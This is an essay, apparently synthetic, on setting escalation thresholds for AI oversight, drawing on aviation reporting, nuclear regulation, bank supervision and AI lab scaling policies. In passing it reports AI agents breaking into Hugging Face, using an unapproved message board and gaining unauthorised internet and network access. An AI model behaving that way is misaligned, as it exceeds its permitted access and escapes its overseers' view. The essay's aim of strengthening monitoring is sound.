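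*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May and June could help him argue this, and the public knows about them mainly because OpenAI published them. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and points to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the break-in. According to The Straits Times, Bonta also describes the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". Without a shared definition of an incident, that figure would be hard to compare with any other lab's.

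### How aviation gets people to report near misses

Companies may conclude from the lawsuit that it is dangerous to be candid. Aviation faced a similar problem in 1974. That December, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

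The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. Experienced aviation staff read the reports, call the reporter if something is unclear, and warn the FAA or airlines about urgent hazards. They then remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name as a dated receipt.

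The receipt has practical value. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
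- the pilot sent the report within ten days.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. These figures don't show how often incidents happen, because reporting is voluntary, several people may describe the same event, and a pilot who expects the FAA to notice a mistake has an extra reason to file. Suppose 1,000 errors occur one year and crews report 10% of them, then 700 occur the next year and crews report 20%. Reports rise from 100 to 140 even though errors fall by 30%. NASA therefore treats the number of reports of a given type of event as the minimum number that occurred, and uses the reports mainly to find hazards.

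AI lacks several of the conditions that make this work in aviation. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. It also has no equivalent of NASA, which pilots trust to receive their reports because it has expert readers and no power to punish. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records and bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, but it gives neither them nor their employers immunity. A pilot also knows first-hand what happened and has a licence to protect. In AI, the evidence is usually in the company's logs and the company bears most of the legal risk, so an employee may be unable to describe a near miss without disclosing trade secrets. Pilots also share aircraft types, airports and procedures, so one crew can immediately learn from another's mistake. Labs have less in common, although Anthropic and Meta have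 also disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

Aviation's immunity would not have covered the break-in, and an AI version probably shouldn't either. Hugging Face suffered damage, and a company that resumes a test after several warnings can't easily claim the result was inadvertent. The events of May and June are much more like those reported to NASA. An OpenAI engineer who saw agents using an unapproved message board in May could have described it to a neutral body without naming the company, and other labs could have searched their own logs for the same behaviour.

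## How are escalation thresholds set and tied to a response?

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge on the spot whether a security alert was serious enough to stop a hacking test, and advised that it was not. An escalation threshold is a rule for deciding such questions, set before the alert arrives. A complete threshold has seven parts, and the bank's rule for its credit model, from the first example, has six of them.

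| Part | In the bank's rule | Likely result if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Actual defaults compared with predicted defaults | Staff pick whichever figure looks best |
| Window | Two months | One bad week sets off an alarm, or a manager waits for a better month |
| Value | 25% above the prediction | People argue about whether the rise is serious |
| Owner | Head of model risk | Everybody assumes that somebody else is dealing with it |
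| Deadline | One week | The review waits until next quarter |
| Required action | Review the model | The alert produces an email and nothing more |
| Condition for standing down | None | The alarm ends too soon, or never |

The bank could add that the alarm ends when defaults have stayed within 10% of the prediction for three months and the head of model risk has corrected the cause. The 10% limit is well below the 25% trigger because an alarm that ended as soon as defaults fell to 24% above the prediction could switch on and off every month.

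### Past performance, risk and legal limits

A threshold's value is usually the hardest part to choose. Suppose the bank also uses an AI agent to decide 20,000 customer refunds a month, and a wrong decision costs it $125 on average. The bank could base the threshold on past performance. If the agent got about 1% of refunds wrong during its trial, an error rate clearly above 1% is unusual and worth investigating. With this method, the bank doesn't have to work out how errors cause harm, but it treats the past error rate as acceptable.

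A risk-based threshold is calculated from the harm that errors cause. Each percentage point of errors means 200 wrong refunds and costs the bank $25,000 a month. If the bank is prepared to lose at most $50,000 a month, the limit is 2%. This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the harm, which is much harder to make for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Legal limits are the simplest to apply. The bank may not pay anyone on a sanctions list, so a single such refund triggers a response, however well the agent performs otherwise.

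### How the US nuclear regulator uses four colours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines all three methods in its Reactor Oversight Process, which it has applied to commercial reactors since April 2000. Its earlier systems graded reactors but did not tie bad grades to a response. In the 1970s the NRC gave grades of A, B or C, where C meant acceptable, and Three Mile Island had B's shortly before its meltdown, according to *Reactor Oversight Process*, Lochbaum's (2016) commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The next system used scores of 1, 2 and 3, where 3 also meant acceptable. Poor scores could put a plant on a watch list, but this led to little beyond observation, and the Dresden plant in Illinois stayed on the list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years.

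Under the earlier system, nearly two reactors a year had to shut down for more than a year to fix accumulated safety problems, compared with two in total during the first 16 years of the new process. Lochbaum says the drop could mean that the NRC had become less aggressive or that clearer expectations helped owners fix problems earlier. He still considers the new process far better than its predecessors.

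The process relies on two kinds of evidence, according to the NRC's *ROP Framework*. Plant operators submit performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. NRC inspectors verify those figures and look for problems the indicators do not cover. Both kinds fall into seven safety areas, called cornerstones, which range from events that could start an accident to emergency planning and security. Each indicator and inspection finding gets one of four colours.

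| Colour | Safety significance of an inspection finding | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | Basis for the shutdown figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Very low | Up to 3 | Normal performance |
| White | Low | More than 3 | Worse than about 95% of plants |
| Yellow | Moderate | More than 6 | Core damage more frequent by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Red | High | More than 25 | Core damage more frequent by 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

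The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80% of capacity. If a reactor had four unplanned shutdowns in 8,000 hours, its indicator would be 4 × 7,000 / 8,000 = 3.5, which is White. In the second quarter of 2016, a fourth shutdown moved the indicator for Salem 2 in New Jersey into White.

### Why the NRC put the lines where it did

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the line between Green and White is meant to identify plants outside the normal range, while allowing for chance differences in how many shutdowns plants have. An industry body supplied each plant's highest recorded value for each indicator. The NRC then set the line at a round number that about 95% of plants had stayed within.

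The agency also considered using the mean plus two standard deviations, but a few very bad plants would have raised both numbers and loosened the standard for everyone. The 95% line does not depend on how bad the worst plants are. Staff also used reactor risk models to confirm that a plant at the line would add less than 1 in 100,000 per year to the frequency of core damage (severe damage to the reactor's fuel).

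A threshold based on past performance can go out of date. King (2026) reports in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that since 2020 US reactors have had about half as many shutdowns a year as in the first five years of the process. The threshold is still three, so it probably now picks out fewer than 5% of plants. That may be fine for a safety standard, but it makes the threshold less useful for spotting a plant that is falling behind the others.

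To set the Yellow and Red lines, the NRC needed a number for unacceptable risk, which its regulations did not contain. For Yellow, it used its guidance on changes to a plant's licensed design, under which it would not accept a change that raised the frequency of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Staff reasoned that poor performance, if uncorrected, would amount to a permanent change of the same kind. For Red, they chose an increase ten times as large. They then varied the number of shutdowns in the risk models to find how many would raise the frequency of core damage by those amounts.

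If the annual chance of a core damage accident rose by 1 in 100,000 at each of the 95 operating reactors in the United States, the country could expect one extra accident about every 1,050 years. If it rose by 1 in 10,000, the country could expect one about every 105 years.

The models did not produce usable thresholds for some indicators, such as radioactivity in the cooling water. The NRC based its thresholds for that indicator on the limits in plants' operating licences. It set no Red threshold because a plant that exceeds the licence limit has to shut down soon anyway.

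Other thresholds rest on expert judgement, sometimes supported by weak arithmetic. For emergency drills, staff estimated 51 failures in 1,410 tasks, a success rate of 96%. They took the square root of that rate, about 9.7%, as the standard deviation, and admitted that this might not be rigorous. They set the White threshold at 90%, slightly above the average minus one standard deviation. But the NRC expected a typical plant to have about 120 such tasks in two years, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. A plant whose success rate fell from 96% to 92% would therefore usually stay Green.

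Thresholds can also change people's behaviour. Some industry representatives worried that counting manual shutdowns would make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. NRC staff tested a replacement indicator for six months, but kept the original because the replacement would probably have missed some shutdowns. An AI operator would create the same problem if it counted how often staff switch a system off and treated a high number as bad performance.

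Before the launch, the NRC compared the indicators with its managers' earlier ratings of 17 reactors as superior, average, declining or on the watch list. The indicators generally distinguished good plants from poor ones but identified average ones less reliably. Davis-Besse in Ohio, later the site of a notorious near miss, was one of the four "average" reactors. Some of the poor plants had design faults that no indicator measured, so the NRC relied on inspections to find those. The test was fairly weak evidence because it showed agreement with managers' opinions rather than an ability to predict accidents.

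### From colours to fixed responses

The NRC converts colours into responses with a table called the action matrix. The version below follows the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), which took effect in May.

| Column | Evidence | What the operator does | What the NRC does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All Green, or White findings that the operator discovered itself | Corrects the problems | Routine inspections |
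| 2 | Any other White | Finds and corrects the causes | Extra inspection; a mid-level manager meets the operator |
| 3 | One Yellow | Also examines whether its safety culture contributed | Larger inspection; the head of the regional office meets senior managers, normally in public |
| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Writes an improvement plan and has outsiders assess its safety culture | Broad inspection; a letter recording the operator's commitments; a meeting with the commissioners, normally within six months; possibly legal orders |
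| 5 | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can run the plant safely | Keeps the reactor shut down | Shutdown order |

The NRC placed five of the 95 US reactors in Column 2 for 2025 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). The matrix leaves room for judgement, especially at the severe end. In Column 4, the letter is the only regulatory action the NRC must take, and no number of Reds automatically puts a plant in Column 5. The agency's executive director can also approve a response that differs from the matrix, but must inform the commissioners.

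A plant cannot leave its column just because the numbers improve. If a White indicator returns to Green before the extra inspection is complete, NRC staff open a White finding in its place and keep it open until the inspection shows that the operator has dealt with the cause. A plant in Column 4 must also meet the commitments in its letter, and may get extra oversight for up to two years afterwards. This is a useful model for AI, where an error rate can fall because fewer difficult cases came in that month.

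The timetable is less suitable for AI systems. Staff review the indicators about five weeks after each quarter ends, so a shutdown on 2 January may not count until early May. A refund agent would make about 80,000 decisions in those four months. Inspectors can, however, act on a serious finding sooner.

### Should several weak signals add up to a strong one?

Until 2015, two White results in the same cornerstone put a plant in Column 3, according to an earlier NRC paper. In December of that year, NRC (2015) announced that it would raise the threshold to three. Since May 2026, no number of White results has been enough to put a plant in Column 3. Safford (2026) recorded that decision in January in *Staff Requirements*.

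The NRC's staff had recommended the change. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, Gavrilas (2025) argued that the response to each White result should match that result's own low significance, and that dropping the rule would free inspectors for other work. No plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated Whites since 2015. She acknowledged that without the rule, a plant with persistent problems might stay in Column 2 for too long. Commissioner Crowell voted against the change. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, he suggested that if no plant had collected three Whites, the rule might be working as intended.

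The record fits both explanations, but other evidence in the staff paper favours Crowell's position. The NRC also counts minor findings that share a theme, such as human error. Plants that reached the threshold for a theme were at least twice as likely as others to show declining performance within the next year, so small problems seem informative when they accumulate. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the agency has decided to cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The case for keeping the rule also looks stronger now, because fewer inspections may leave fewer signals to count.

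The same programme shows how strongly the number of alarms can depend on a threshold. In 2015 the NRC raised the number of similar findings that counted as a theme from four a year to six. Gavrilas reports that the old rule would have produced 89 alarms over the following decade. The new one produced six, and a broader test that the NRC added produced another 12. Half of the 89 would have lasted only one assessment period, so many were perhaps noise. But some inspectors complained that the new thresholds were too high to be useful.

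In May 2026, the NRC also stopped counting White findings that operators discover themselves. This gives operators a reason to look for problems, much as aviation's reporting system does for pilots, but also a reason to argue about who found a problem first.

### The Basel traffic light

The NRC's colours do not show how often a threshold will be wrong, but bank supervisors have calculated this for the value-at-risk models described earlier. These models estimate a loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, counts the days out of 250 on which losses exceeded the estimate. Up to four such days is green, five to nine is amber, and ten or more is red.

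The arithmetic works equally well for AI. Suppose the bank rechecks 250 randomly chosen refunds and tolerates an error rate of 1%. It should expect 2.5 errors on average, but the number will vary by chance. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly k errors is:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k refunds out of 250. Adding up these probabilities gives the chance of a false alarm, and repeating the sum with a higher error rate gives the chance of a missed alarm. The table uses figures from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

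| Errors needed for an alarm | False alarm (true rate 1%) | Missed alarm (true rate 2%) | Missed alarm (true rate 3%) | Missed alarm (true rate 5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 86.9% | 52.4% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

If the alarm is set at five errors, an agent that meets the standard will trigger it about 11% of the time, while an agent with twice the tolerated error rate will go undetected about 44% of the time. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed ones. The Basel Committee rejected a single threshold because no number of errors keeps both risks low.

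An amber result could come from a good model or a bad one, while a red result, in the Basel Committee's words, "almost certainly indicates a problem" with the model. After an amber result, supervisors are therefore supposed to encourage the bank to provide more information before they act. In the meantime, the bank has to hold more capital against losses. The multiplier in the capital formula is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone.

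Five bad days in 250 suggest that losses exceed the estimate 2% of the time instead of 1%. If losses follow a normal distribution, estimates would have to be about 13% higher to correct this, which explains the step from 1.50 to 1.70 (1.50 × 1.13 ≈ 1.70). The extra capital roughly makes up for the suspected fault before anyone knows whether it exists. An AI operator could respond to an amber result similarly by having staff check a larger share of decisions until the cause is clear.

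Checking more cases reduces both kinds of error. With 1,000 refunds and an alarm at 15 errors, a good agent causes a false alarm about 8% of the time, and an agent with a 2% error rate goes undetected only about 10% of the time. All these figures hold only if errors are independent. If the agent misreads one merchant's receipts and the sample includes several of them, the errors will cluster, and false alarms will be more common than the table shows.

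### Why repeated looks cause more false alarms

The Basel table gives the chance of misjudging an agent from a single batch of 250, but the bank will check a new batch every month. If five errors trigger an alarm, a good agent has a 0.892^12, or about 25%, chance of getting through a year without a false alarm. The bank should therefore expect about three years in four to include at least one false alarm.

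Researchers who run clinical trials have the same problem when they check the results before the trial ends. Suppose a drug has no effect and each check has a 5% chance of falsely showing one. If five checks used separate groups of patients, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. In a real trial, each check also includes all the earlier patients, so the results overlap and the chance is about 14%, which is still nearly three times the 5% the researchers intended.

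Stopping boundaries correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. The table shows two common versions for five evenly spaced looks. Researchers may stop the trial only if the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug does nothing, is below the figure shown.

| Look | Pocock boundary | O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
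| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes it very hard to stop early and leaves the final test almost unchanged, which suits researchers who expect to finish the trial. The Pocock boundary is equally strict at every look, so it is probably the better model for AI monitoring, where detecting problems late can be harmful. A later method, alpha spending, lets researchers change the number and timing of looks if they decide in advance how quickly to use up the 5%.

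A running AI system differs from a trial in that it has no final look. However strict a fixed threshold is, a good system will cross it eventually if monitoring continues for long enough. The bank can instead set a limit for each year. To keep the chance of a false alarm at about 5% a year with 12 monthly batches, each batch can have a chance of only about 0.4%, which means an alarm at eight errors. The disadvantage is a longer wait when something really is wrong:

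| Errors needed for an alarm | At least one false alarm in a year (true rate 1%) | Average wait for an alarm (true rate 2%) | Average wait for an alarm (true rate 5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 75% | 1.8 months | 1.0 month |
| 7 | 15% | 4.2 months | 1.0 month |
| 8 | 5% | 7.6 months | 1.1 months |
| 10 | 0.4% | 33 months | 1.2 months |

The choice of threshold matters a great deal when an agent has become slightly worse, but little when it has become much worse, because any of these values will catch a large decline almost at once. Adding measures also leads to more false alarms: if the bank tracks ten unrelated measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

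### A three-level escalation table

The bank could combine these ideas for its refund agent by having staff recheck 250 random refunds each month and having software check every refund before the money leaves the bank.

| | Level 1: investigate | Level 2: restrict | Level 3: stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Wrong decisions in the random sample | Wrong decisions in the random sample | Attempts to pay someone on a sanctions list, or an account that is not the customer's |
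| Window | One month | One month, or two months in a row | Every refund, as it happens |
| Value | 5 to 7 errors | 8 or more in one month, or 5 or more in each of two months | One attempt |
| Owner | Refunds manager | Head of model risk | Duty manager, after software has stopped the agent |
| Deadline | Five working days | One working day | 30 minutes |
| Required action | Trace each error to its cause | Have staff approve all refunds above $100 | Cancel the agent's login, hold its unpaid refunds and inform the oversight committee |
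| Condition for standing down | Cause corrected, and 4 errors or fewer next month | Cause corrected, and fewer than 15 errors in 1,000 new checks | Investigation complete, and the committee approves a restart in writing |

Level 3 stops the agent automatically, as circuit breakers halt trading on a stock exchange, because the agent could make hundreds of payments before a manager reads the alert. The other two levels leave time for judgement because a monthly sample can't prove much on its own. The bank should also count any month in which staff check fewer than 250 refunds as Level 1. Otherwise, a busy team could avoid alarms by skipping the checks.

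An agent that keeps to the 1% standard will reach Level 1 in about one month out of ten, which takes some of the refunds manager's time but does not interrupt the service. It will reach Level 2 by chance about once in six years. If its error rate rises to 2%, it will reach Level 2 after 3.8 months on average. Without the rule about two months in a row, the average would be 7.6 months, so letting weak signals add up halves the delay. But a single threshold at seven errors would do almost as well, with an average of 4.2 months and about the same rate of false alarms.

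In those 3.8 months, the extra errors would cost the bank about $95,000. If that is too much, the bank can check 1,000 refunds a month and move to Level 2 at 15 errors. It would then catch the same agent in the first month about 90% of the time, but it would also restrict a good agent about once a year.

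## Do pre-agreed thresholds hold when acting on them is costly?

The refund agent's escalation table is easy to follow in a quiet month. Suppose staff find eight wrong decisions in the December sample, while customers are returning their holiday gifts. Under the table, the head of model risk must now have staff approve every refund above $100. If those make up a quarter of the month's 20,000 refunds and each approval takes six minutes, the bank needs 500 extra hours of staff time in its busiest weeks. The head of customer service points out that eight errors could be chance and asks to wait for the January sample.

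The case for a binding rule is that people judge such requests badly under pressure. The drawbacks of acting are certain and immediate, and the person who bears them is present, while the benefit is an uncertain number of future errors avoided. The bank could weigh the two more fairly in the autumn, when it wrote the table. A rule without exceptions also encourages people to fix problems early. If the refunds manager knows that eight errors will bring restrictions in any season, she or he has a reason to fix the cause after five.

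The argument against following pre-agreed thresholds is that they can be blunt or wrong. The table's threshold depends only on the number of errors, so eight $5 errors trigger a restriction but four $10,000 errors do not. If all eight errors involved one new type of gift card, the bank could instead exclude that card and let the agent handle everything else. Thresholds also encourage gaming, because a checker who has already found seven errors has a reason to pass the next doubtful case.

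### A leak within the limit

The reactor at Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant, belonged to a company called FirstEnergy. The water that cools such a reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can eat through ordinary steel. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes several signs of trouble that appeared while the plant stayed below that limit:

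| Sign | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unidentified leakage | 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998 | 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning acid off the air coolers | Seldom necessary | 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
| Filters in the radiation monitors | Replaced about once a month | Clogged hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002 |
| Rust in the filters | | Dark particles of iron oxide, noted in 1999 |

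The NRC rated the plant Green on every measure from April 2000, when its colour system began, until workers discovered the damage in 2002. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak that caused the damage released about 0.025 gallons a minute, one fortieth of the limit. The limit dated from 1973 and was based on what the technology of the time could measure, not on how much leakage could damage the steel. Comparing leakage with the plant's own earlier levels would have been more informative, since it was at least two and a half times as high after the repair.

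NRC inspectors at the plant knew about the leakage, the acid and the rust, but did not know what they could mean. FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers a routine job. The new oversight process restricted inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so inspectors stopped mentioning the leakage in them. Because the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, it gave the plant less attention.

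### The shutdown order that the NRC dropped

The NRC also had a stricter rule that allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel and the parts connected to it. A plant that found any had to shut down within 36 hours. In spring 2001, another plant found serious cracks in its nozzles, the tubes that pass through the vessel's lid. That August, the NRC asked owners of the reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify a delay. Inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it stopped the reactor for refuelling at the end of March.

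The NRC thought Davis-Besse was probably leaking, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. But it believed it needed direct proof to enforce the rule against leakage, and it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. It therefore drafted a shutdown order on the more general ground of a potential hazard. It had no guidance for such a decision, so it used its guidance on licence changes. In September, staff concluded that the plant met only one of the five safety principles in that guidance.

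In late November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order was with the commissioners and asked what the company could do to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor 7°F cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing", but the agency accepted them within days.

The NRC's own risk estimate was a reason to refuse the delay. The agency estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year of a nozzle failure that released coolant, and a chance of about 1 in 370 that such an accident would damage the core. Multiplied together, these add about 1 in 18,500 per year to the frequency of core damage, more than five times the limit of 1 in 100,000 in the borrowed guidance. The NRC had also used the 1 in 100,000 figure to set its Yellow threshold. Officials replied that the extra risk would last only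 seven weeks, but the estimated risk for those seven weeks was also ten times the level in the agency's guidance on relaxing a plant's technical rules.

In March 2002, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel's lid. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, and only a lining three sixteenths of an inch thick was holding back the pressurised water. The lining had bulged and begun to crack. The NRC later estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that it could have held for another 2 to 13 months. If it had burst, preventing a meltdown would have depended on the backup systems. The two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, compared with about $60 million for a routine refuelling.

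The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy money had largely driven the delay, and that staff had informally demanded "absolute proof" of danger. The NRC's chairman rejected both findings on behalf of the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He argued that the staff had unanimously agreed the delay raised no significant safety concern, that the inspection confirmed their predictions about the cracks, and that it was unfair to judge them by corrosion they did not know about. GAO could not determine the motive for the delay, because the NRC had not documented key meetings and did not send FirstEnergy its reasons until a year later.

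Meserve's point about the delay is reasonable, since it added seven weeks to corrosion that had gone undetected for at least four years, and the more damaging mistakes came earlier. But the decision is still good evidence of how a deadline can slip under pressure. The NRC had invited owners to justify missing the date without specifying how strong a justification had to be, so the deadline became negotiable.

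The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the NRC and the industry for failing to follow up on earlier cases, the plant for neglecting safety problems, and the NRC for failing to put together information it already had. Tests had shown that boric acid could corrode steel by about four inches a year at leakage rates too small to measure directly, but few NRC staff knew the results. Senior managers endorsed 49 of the 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

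GAO also recommended specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC refused, saying its existing guidance was sufficient. In its first 28 years, the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep.

### A bank rule that worked too late

Congress tried harder to remove discretion from bank supervision. In 1991, GAO's *Bank Supervision* concluded that regulators should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases it examined. It proposed a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to respond to specific unsafe practices. It also warned that a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do, usually falls only after other problems have appeared.

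The law that Congress passed that year followed only part of this advice. Its best-known section, called prompt corrective action, sorts banks into five categories by their capital and requires regulators to take increasingly severe measures as a bank moves down the categories. Another section covers management, earnings and loan quality, which signal trouble earlier than capital does, but it allows regulators to act without requiring them to.

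Capital is a late sign of a bank's trouble because it falls only when the bank records losses. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and $8 million in capital, and in March the borrowers behind $10 million of those loans stop paying. The bank hopes they will recover and records little loss. In December it accepts that it has lost $6 million, and its capital drops to $2 million. A threshold for overdue loans could have triggered a response in March. By December, few investors will want to put new money into the bank.

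The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test of the 1991 law. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that more than 300 banks failed, at a cost of almost $60 billion to the fund that insures deposits. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action and then failed caused a loss to the fund. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through the process. That comparison leaves out banks that recovered. Regulators said the process had encouraged some banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly, but it did not achieve its main aim of preventing large losses.

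A review by inspectors general, published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), concluded that regulators had implemented the rule appropriately but that its reliance on capital limited its effect. Regulators did no better when they had discretion to act on earlier signals. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average, yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days before the bank failed or its capital fell below the threshold. In GAO's tests, measures of loan quality and of liquidity (a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time) both helped to predict failure.

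Some evidence suggests that earlier action helps. Among credit unions under a similar rule, GAO found that the survivors were more likely to have faced corrective action before their capital became very low. But they may also have been declining more slowly, which would have given the regulator and the managers more time. *Fixing prompt corrective action* cites research showing that average loss rates at failed banks were higher after the 1991 law than before it, though the severity of the crisis could explain part of that increase. The article proposes replacing the capital ratios with a measure based on loans and other assets that have stopped paying.

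### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open warnings

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). It had also failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis and had removed its protection against rising interest rates.

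In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (Federal Reserve, 2023). Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the review, which blamed the bank's board and managers first. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they identified. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* reports that supervisors had delayed action to gather more evidence. Barr wanted a culture in which they could "act in the face of uncertainty". American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* summarises a further finding, that lighter rules after a 2018 law, together with a change in supervisory policy, had made effective supervision harder.

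A time limit for each serious warning would probably work better than a rule that restricts a bank once it has a certain number of open warnings. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that examiners had behaved too much like management consultants, and that they needed to concentrate on the main financial risks rather than get tougher or write more rules. If many of the 31 warnings concerned internal procedures, a rule that counted them could restrict a bank with poor paperwork before one with a single fatal weakness. Under a time limit, a bank that has not fixed its liquidity problems within six months might have to stop growing until it does.

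### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have written similar thresholds for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft once a model reached certain capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons. If the company could not put these safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

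The policy had some effect while the cost of following it was moderate. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for some models, including filters that block requests related to weapons. The company has said that it applied the safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and it judged the cost to the business reasonable.

On 24 February 2026, before reaching the higher levels, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently claim that they were safe, but the results were not enough to show that they were dangerous. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third,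 one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds an argument about competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models. The policy concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. It keeps a few commitments for particular situations:

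| Situation, in Anthropic's judgement | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

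A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is also when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended Anthropic's policy change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the rope is useful to Odysseus because he cannot untie it when he hears the sirens. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly, since it could have kept the old wording and defined the higher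 levels so loosely that it would always meet them. Still, the change shows that a threshold does little to bind a company that can rewrite it.

### Three pauses in 2026

Companies did stop some work later in the year, but apparently without a written threshold that required it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay on 30 November in an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

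| Pause | Circumstances | Written threshold that required it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August: some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face | None known |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet | None known |
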